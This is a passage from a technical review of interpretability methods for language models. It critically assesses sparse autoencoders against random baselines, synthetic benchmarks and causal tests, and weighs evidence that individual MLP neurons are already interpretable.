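One reply to this result is that the SAE is correctly describing what a random network does. Suppose the input is a sparse sum, $x = Dz + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying it by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\epsilon.$$

A random linear layer changes the dictionary but leaves the code $z$ unchanged. It therefore preserves any sparse structure in the text, and an SAE that finds this structure has found a real property of the text.

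Random networks may also create sparse structure. Heap and colleagues passed sparse toy data and unstructured Gaussian noise through a small random network with a ReLU. Before this step, SAEs could represent the sparse data with much sparser codes than the noise, for the same share of variance explained. Afterwards, the difference was much smaller. The experiments don't show whether preserving sparse structure from the input or creating it matters more in full-size transformers.

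A trained network may also have learned features even when the average scores are similar. If 90% of its features responded to single tokens, the average score would reveal little about the other 10%. The result from Heap and colleagues means that a good explanation is weak evidence of a learned concept, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. A researcher interested in one feature could check whether any feature from a random network fires on the same tokens.

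### Known features that SAEs miss

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested the method itself on synthetic data with a known dictionary. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The SAEs had 3,200 features and the right sparsity level.

When all the true features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 (counting only matches with a cosine similarity above 0.8), and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also found almost none. These three still explained about 67% of the variance. In a second test, the features' frequencies ranged from 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 316,000, which is more realistic. TopK then found 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance.

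The SAEs found almost only common features, so the figure of 7% to 9% overstates the failure. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. An SAE can therefore describe much of what happens in the data while missing most of the features, but it is still unlikely to find a particular rare one.

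The test was also very hard. By the rule of thumb from the section on provable recovery, with a constant of 2, recovering codes with 20 active features out of 3,200 takes about 200 dimensions, and these data had only 100. But TopK recovered the directions almost perfectly when the features were equally common, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why the other three SAEs did worse in that case. TopK isn't reliably better at this, though, since it failed almost completely in Choi and colleagues' largest synthetic test.

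The true features in these tests occurred independently. On SynthSAEBench, which includes correlated features, TopK again did best. With 20 active features, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest learned direction was 0.64 for TopK and 0.32 for BatchTopK. With 100 active features, these figures rose to 0.83 and 0.49.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some of their parts fixed at random values:

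- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions stay random, but the encoder can learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move but must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weighted sums that determine when features fire stay random, while the thresholds and dictionary directions can learn.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features and 160 active at a time, averaged over three seeds:

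| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Detecting a concept with five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Explanations of features scored 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. The frozen encoder did much worse here, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

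Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match trained SAEs, and that standard scores can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The second conclusion is better supported than the first. Their main comparison uses the best baseline for each test, but no single baseline matches the trained SAEs on all of them. Across three network layers and two types of SAE, the fully trained version explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and was significantly better at single-feature detection in 21 and at editing in 20.

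The soft-frozen directions are also far from random. The limit of 0.8 allows a direction made of 0.8 times its random start and 0.6 times a perpendicular direction. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, almost any true feature is nearly perpendicular to the random start, so the learned direction can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. The best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.1. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a similarity of about 0.3. At that limit, scores fell from 0.66 to 0.64 for single-feature detection and from 0.73 to 0.68 for editing.

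When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn when each feature should fire. Explanation and detection scores depend on when features fire, so features with random directions can score well. The frozen encoder is the better control for these two tests, and it had the lowest scores for explanations and single-feature detection. Its detection score of 0.64 is still well above chance (0.5) because the test selects the best of tens of thousands of random firing patterns, and a few of these will track a given concept by luck.

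The editing test has a different weakness, because an edit that does nothing still scores about 0.5. The test swaps feature values between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo". The aim is to make the model place Paris in Japan while still associating it with French, and the score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the others stay the same. On a later Gemma layer and a layer of Llama 3 8B, fully trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 and the baselines 0.48 to 0.52. The similar scores there may only mean that hardly any of the edits worked.

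Even so, the baselines are useful for comparing penalties and training methods. Fixing every direction at random lowered single-feature detection by only 0.03. BeFOND's lead over the best SAE on a similar test was half that, so a lead this small is weak evidence of which method found better directions.

### A perfect match that never fires

Researchers can test whether a feature affects the output by setting it to zero (ablation) or by raising or lowering its value (steering). *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) applies both to a toy network that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions and keeps 22 of them. Bal trained a good TopK SAE with four active features and a deliberately poor one with 13, then matched each true feature to the SAE direction with the highest absolute cosine similarity.

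Bal's detailed results don't support the abstract's claim that up to 77% of the features that passed a similarity threshold of 0.90 were "causally inert", meaning that the matched SAE feature never fired when the true feature was present. The figure comes from the poor SAE, where 17 of all 22 matched pairs were inert, but Bal reports only one of those 17 as above 0.90. When Bal repeated the experiment with tighter control of numerical randomness, 3 of 18 matches above the threshold were inert in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in the good one.

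All five cases had the same cause. The toy network had stored some pairs of features in opposite directions, and the SAE learned one direction for each pair. Because the SAE's codes can't be negative, each learned feature fired for one member of its pair and never for the other. Absolute similarity ignores the sign, so the direction counted as a near-perfect match for both. Requiring a positive similarity would have ruled out all five matches. The result is therefore mainly a warning about the matching rule, but Song and colleagues' consistency score also uses absolute values.

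In one steering test, Bal gave the shared SAE feature a negative value, which the SAE itself can never produce. This raised the output for the true feature that the SAE had missed, and the rise was 310 times the average change in the other outputs. Ablating the same SAE feature had no effect because it was already zero. Steering can therefore work very well with an SAE feature that never fires for the concept.

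Bal also tested an SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts and a lower similarity threshold of 0.5. Only seven matches passed the threshold, and one of them never fired. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

### Testing a feature at natural values

In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) looked for a similar gap in larger models. They examined two SAE features that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B in 2025. One fires more on names of films, cities, songs and basketball players that the model knows, and the other fires more on those it doesn't. Steering with the "unknown" feature makes the chat version of the model decline to answer, which might suggest that the model uses this feature to decide when to decline.

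Che and Li reproduced the steering effect. With steering, the model declined to answer 79% of questions about unknown names, up from 33%. However, the steering method adds a vector about twice as long as the activation. They also tested changing the feature at just one token. Setting it to a value near the top of its natural range raised the share of declined questions by only 1.5 percentage points, which is not distinguishable from zero. Setting it to the value reached by steering raised the share by 12 points.

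They then paired each question about a known name with a similar one about an unknown name and exchanged the feature's values between them. Suppose the model normally declines a share $p_{\text{known}}$ of the first kind and $p_{\text{unknown}}$ of the second. The first test, installation, gives each known-name question the feature value of its partner, which changes the share declined to $p_{\text{installed}}$. The score is

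$$\frac{p_{\text{installed}} - p_{\text{known}}}{p_{\text{unknown}} - p_{\text{known}}}.$$

A result of 1 means the feature's value is enough to reproduce the whole difference in behaviour. Removal does the reverse. It gives each unknown-name question its partner's value and measures how much of the difference disappears. A third test, rescue, disrupts the model at an earlier point and measures how much of the behaviour returns when the feature is restored to its natural value.

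| What they changed | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown name" feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | – |
| "Known name" feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | – |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 grammar features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The known–unknown direction is computed without an SAE, as the difference between the average activations for known and unknown names. The grammar features come from work by Marks and colleagues on how a model chooses between "is" and "are". Their scores are based on how strongly the model favors one verb form over the other, instead of the share of questions it declines.

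None of the four results for the single SAE features is distinguishable from zero. The test used only 148 pairs of questions, so it could have missed a moderate effect, but another experiment makes the negative result for the "known name" feature more convincing. The model was 11.2 points more accurate when a question used something's common name instead of a rare alias. Copying the whole activation from the common name to the alias recovered 10.6 of these points, while copying only the "known name" feature changed accuracy by −0.2 points. The activation at that token therefore contained the information that improved accuracy, but this feature didn't carry it.

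The grammar results show that SAE features can pass such tests. But the results involved only 147 features across six places in a very small model, and they depended on how Che and Li wrote the feature values into the model. With a second procedure, which matched the requested values more closely, rescue fell from 0.88 to 0.56.

Ablating (removing) a feature may have little effect even when the model uses it, because other features carrying the same information can make up for the loss. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of features behind a chatbot's persona, reports that ablating one feature rarely changed the behaviour linked to it. The study therefore relies on steering in both directions, while acknowledging that this takes the model outside its normal range. Steering can then produce effects that the feature never has in normal use.

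The sparsity penalty can further complicate these tests by splitting a concept into several features. Each may then carry only a small part of the effect, even though the model uses the concept as a whole. In Gemma, installing the ordinary known–unknown direction reproduced more of the difference than installing either SAE feature, but only 27%, so splitting is probably not the full explanation there.

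Even a feature with strong effects can have a misleading name. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares features on introspective questions and on practical ones, such as how to make tomato soup, and argues that these names can describe when a feature fires without describing what it does. Ma and colleagues conclude from their tests of reasoning features that a name may not even describe when a feature fires.

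### Finding concepts and acting on them

How much these problems matter depends on what the features are for. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes discovering unknown concepts from acting on known ones. In discovery, a researcher might ask which properties of a headline predict clicks. An SAE can supply thousands of candidates, such as "mentions a protest" or "asks a question". The researcher can then label which new headlines have a promising property and check whether it still predicts clicks.

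This use requires little trust in the SAE because the evidence comes from the headlines. It doesn't matter whether the language model uses the feature or whether another penalty would have split it in two. Even a feature from a random network could suggest a good hypothesis. A biased penalty can still hide good hypotheses, but it doesn't help a bad one pass a fair test on new data.

Peng, Movva and colleagues also use "discovery" for finding the concepts a language model uses to do addition or write poetry. An SAE can suggest candidate concepts here too, but a conclusion about the model needs the stronger causal tests. Whether the researcher knew the concept in advance seems to matter less than whether the final claim can be checked without the SAE.

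*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of detecting known concepts in Gemma 2 9B, classifiers trained on SAE codes and the simpler method of training classifiers directly on activations. According to the summary by Peng, Movva and colleagues, the 113 tasks included recognising basketball players' names and happy tweets. The SAE classifiers did no better than the simpler ones under any of the conditions tested, including scarce data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels.

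Peng, Movva and colleagues attribute this to the information an SAE loses. An SAE computes its code from the activation, so the code can't contain anything the activation lacks. But lost information doesn't fully explain the results with scarce data. If an SAE had already separated out the relevant concept, a classifier could learn it from fewer examples, which might outweigh the loss. The SAEs showed no such advantage, which is some evidence that their features weren't especially well suited to these tasks. It is weaker evidence about whether they are true features, because an ordinary linear classifier can already find a concept that has its own direction.

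AxBench, Wu and colleagues' 2025 benchmark of 500 concepts, gave similar results on Gemma 2 2B. Four simpler methods detected concepts better than SAEs did, and prompting and fine-tuning were also better than SAEs at making the model write about a chosen concept. Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of SAE research in response to such findings.

Later results are more favourable. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' FISTA dictionary, for example, did slightly better than raw activations at classifying text. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAEs can beat simple baselines at steering with a better procedure for selecting features. Its pipeline worked almost as well without the step that checks a feature's effect on the output. The paper nevertheless describes steering as controlled damage to the model, which makes steering less useful in products. These gains show that the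 choice of dictionary and features matters, but a method can be good at steering without revealing how the model normally works.

### When a feature is missing

Claims that a model lacks a concept need the most caution. If someone searches an SAE for a deception feature and finds none, the model may still represent deception. The concept may be too rare for the SAE to have learned it, as most of the true features were in Korznikov and colleagues' second synthetic test. More specific features may have absorbed it, or the model may represent it in several dimensions. Another training run could also produce a deception feature, since separate runs share only some of their features.

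A simple calculation shows how little a missing feature proves. Suppose we start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model represents the concept. Suppose also that an SAE would contain a recognisable feature for it 40% of the time if the model does represent it, and never if it doesn't. Failing to find a feature then lowers the probability to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5} = 0.375.$$

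Three independent failures would lower it to about 18%. But sparse autoencoders with the same penalty and sparsity level tend to miss the same features, so failures in three training runs would lower it by less.

If researchers can collect labelled examples of a concept, a classifier trained directly on the activations is a better test of whether the model represents it than a search for a single SAE feature. In the board-game experiments, researchers relying on single SAE features would have concluded that the models lacked many facts about the board that such a classifier could easily detect.

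## Reading the network's own neurons instead

A classifier trained on activations can show that a model represents a concept, but only if somebody first thinks of the concept and collects examples. In late 2026 several researchers argued for reading the network's individual neurons, another alternative to learned dictionaries. If the neurons are already sparse and mostly understandable, the concepts researchers find need not depend on a sparsity penalty.

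### A dictionary that comes with the network

These neurons sit in the MLP, the part of each transformer layer that processes every token separately. In most recent language models, neuron $i$ computes two weighted sums of the incoming activation $x$, passes one of them through SiLU (a smooth relative of ReLU) and multiplies the results:

$$h_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x).$$

The MLP then adds $\sum_i h_i w_i$ to the activation, where $w_i$ is a fixed output vector for each neuron.

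This sum has the same form as $Dz$ in sparse coding, with the neurons' values as the code and their output vectors as the dictionary. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons per layer, and its activations have 4,096 dimensions. Ordinary training sets both the code and the dictionary, with no penalty on the number of active neurons. Neurons can take negative values, so researchers often treat the two signs, or poles, as separate units. The neurons account only for what the MLPs add to the activation, and word vectors and the attention layers contribute the rest.

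Researchers had tried to interpret individual neurons before and mostly given up. Anthropic (2023) wrote in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The median neuron in the paper's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

### Was the early evidence misread?

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition in neurons. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce that evidence. The best-known example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

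Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects V shapes, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay. Flames and the spray from a fireboat also activate it, while round objects like balls and wheels lower its activation. The older interpretation relied on synthetic images that an algorithm had adjusted to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. The training photographs included so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in these images whether or not they were needed to activate the neuron.

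Another famous example was a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. If this were superposition, later neurons would have to recover the car feature from that combination, and Cammarata found that none do. The supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and have two matching sides.

InceptionV1's last layer also had almost no interpretable neurons, which Cammarata attributes to the architecture. With later design improvements and the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable, though smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars instead of several for different kinds of car.

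In a more extreme test, one layer was cut from 480 neurons to 10 and the network was retrained from scratch. 高 reports that the ten neurons were interpretable but broader, and that one covered curves that ten separate detectors had divided by angle. This counts against the idea that a crowded network always mixes unrelated things. It is weaker evidence against superposition in general, because Elhage and colleagues' toy networks overlap features only when they are sparse enough. A network with denser features could keep a few important ones and drop the rest.

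Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows offshoots during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This is plausible, but a long enough chain can connect almost any two things. Watching the offshoots appear in order during training would test the explanation better than inventing a chain afterwards. A useful control would be to mix examples from different neurons at random and count how often people still find a convincing chain.

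Older networks may be harder to understand through their neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components gave more complete and more interpretable explanations of the image model AlexNet than neurons did. That fits Cammarata's point about architecture, but it also means researchers have to check each new kind of network.

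### Counting a neuron's jobs

In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend heavily on definitions. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, so including weaker activations gives it more jobs.

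The Titanic neuron also seemed to have unrelated functions, but closer inspection showed that it was often predicting "boat" as the next word. The automated tool missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text. That correction seems right, but re-examining only the apparent failures can only raise the estimate, so the neurons that the tool passed need the same scrutiny.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion study from Goodfire, defines a neuron's job by what it does in the network. For each firing, the researchers trace which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons it affected, then group similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have either a single mode or one with by far the largest causal effect. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons have unrelated jobs.

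The number of modes depends on how finely the clustering divides the patterns and on how much a rare mode counts. One neuron in the study responds to Colorado but has a rare tornado mode. Judged by its overall effect, it is a Colorado neuron, but that label would mislead someone studying how the model handles tornadoes. The study uses random directions as baselines. A small number of modes supports the case for neurons only if random directions have more modes under the same clustering rules.

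*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looks at what a neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John" to the output. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

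In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a percentage of cases, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons contribute only one concept. A neuron that never contributes two concepts at once could still contribute unrelated concepts on different inputs, for instance depending on its sign.

The count also depends on the J-lens, the tool that Shone and Dunlap use to translate output vectors into words. It averages the model's responses to small changes in its activations over many positions in text. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some of these positions are very noisy and corrupt the average. An improved version removes most of the noisy positions.

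### How many neurons a token needs

Tigges and colleagues tested whether neurons are sparse by setting the weakest ones to zero. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. In each layer, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and zeroed the other 92.2%. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%.

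A small percentage rise in a model's loss can mean a large drop in ability. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) recommends converting such a rise into an equivalent reduction in training compute. For a model with a loss of 2.0, under the 2022 Chinchilla scaling law, a 2.9% rise is equivalent to losing about two thirds of the training compute. SAEs look worse by this standard, even though Bushnaq considered inserting an SAE at only one layer, while Tigges and colleagues pruned every layer. He estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of 2024 was usually equivalent to losing at least nine tenths of the compute.

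inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the pruning test on 23 models and asked how many neurons each must keep to stay within the same 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have far more neurons, so the number needed for each token went up in every family of ordinary, non-expert models:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
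|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer. An SAE typically uses 32 to 200 features but loses more accuracy. Even if every neuron had a clear label, a person could not read 4,600 labels per layer for every token.

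Goodfire's model needs fewer neurons, but the published figure of 7.8% excludes an expert that processes every token, which the researchers didn't prune. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. If that expert's neurons can be pruned along with the rest, the model needs 12%, or roughly 550 per layer.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective on the tokens they received, but the neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

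Keeping the 320 strongest neurons is a TopK rule, so the test reintroduces a sparsity limit after training. If a rare concept is spread over 100 neurons that each contribute a little, and all of them fall below the cutoff, the concept would disappear, much as the varied part of reasoning did under a penalty in Ma and colleagues' model. The average loss would hardly change, because the concept is rare.

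### Descriptions, detection and steering

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways. A language model given the description distinguished text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token, the simulation undid 73% of the reversible damage from removing the neuron. Agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

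The simulation is the most demanding of the three, because it checks strength as well as presence and measures the effect on the model. The 95% figure comes from a comparison with random text, which is an easy test because almost no random text mentions Colorado. A description that mentions only Colorado could pass even if the neuron also fired on Utah. And if a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, a judge that is right 95% of the time, whether or not the neuron fires, will be wrong about roughly 98% of the passages it flags.

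The results also depend on which texts the researchers use. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. These tests matter because one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The post also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

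*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares neurons with trained methods on practical tasks. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions and the words their output vectors promote. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did.

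The selection needed no labelled examples, so the neurons weren't just the ones that happened to score best on the test out of several hundred thousand. This makes neurons a useful starting point for a concept with no labelled data. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. But good steering doesn't show that a neuron has one fixed meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He used gradient descent to produce this behaviour, so neurons may rarely share it, but a label based on one strength may still fail at another.

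### Concepts that need many neurons

Facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that a model usually keeps getting a fact right until researchers change a large number of neurons. Most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so researchers can still read the fact from them, but doing so requires a rule for which neurons belong together and how much each one counts. A weighted group of neurons is a direction in the space of neuron values. Searching for the smallest useful groups is sparse dictionary learning, so researchers still have to choose a sparsity penalty.

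Superposition could also be absent from the neurons but present elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, the running total that layers read from and add to. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the network has neurons, so it needs compression more, and superposition in both places would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, clean neurons would be weak evidence about whether SAEs trained on the residual stream find true features.

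That bottleneck also makes neurons harder to interpret. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) hold the older view that neurons mix features. They add that even units that each represented a single feature would have misleading connections, because they all pass information through the same limited space. Two units can have a strong weight between them even if they are never active together. Researchers who labelled every neuron would therefore still have to work out which connections the model uses.

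### Comparing neurons with SAE features

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, come closest to a direct comparison. They tested how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, such as "is" and "are". They ranked neurons or SAE features by estimated importance, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average values. If $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb, the score is

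$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{kept}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}},$$

where "none" means that every unit is at its average. A score of 1 means that the kept units reproduce the full preference.

Earlier studies had compared SAE features with the MLP's output, which mixes the neurons' contributions together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. When they ranked units with the usual method, integrated gradients, SAE features still did somewhat better. With another method, RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and the gap closed. Whether SAE features looked sparser than neurons therefore depended partly on how the researchers estimated importance.

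Verb agreement is common and simple, and these tests used four sentence templates. The SAEs were ready-made, so the experiment didn't vary the penalty. A fuller comparison would train SAEs with several penalties on the output of one MLP, matched so that they damage the model's predictions equally. It would count how many neurons or features each concept needs, include rare concepts, and test descriptions on near misses as well as random text. It should change units only within their natural range, as Che and Li did. People could judge both kinds of unit without knowing which was which. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) uses human observers in such a comparison for image models.

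高 reports Cammarata's finding that SAE features respond several times more broadly than neurons, but breadth alone doesn't show which are real. A feature for all cars is broader than one for sports cars but no less real. A more informative test would check whether SAE directions match the neurons' output vectors, and whether the matching directions are also the ones that survive a change of penalty. If they are, neurons could help identify which learned features come from the network. If SAEs with different penalties agree on a direction that matches no single neuron, and changing it within its natural range of values has the expected effect, the network probably uses a concept that a list of neurons would miss.
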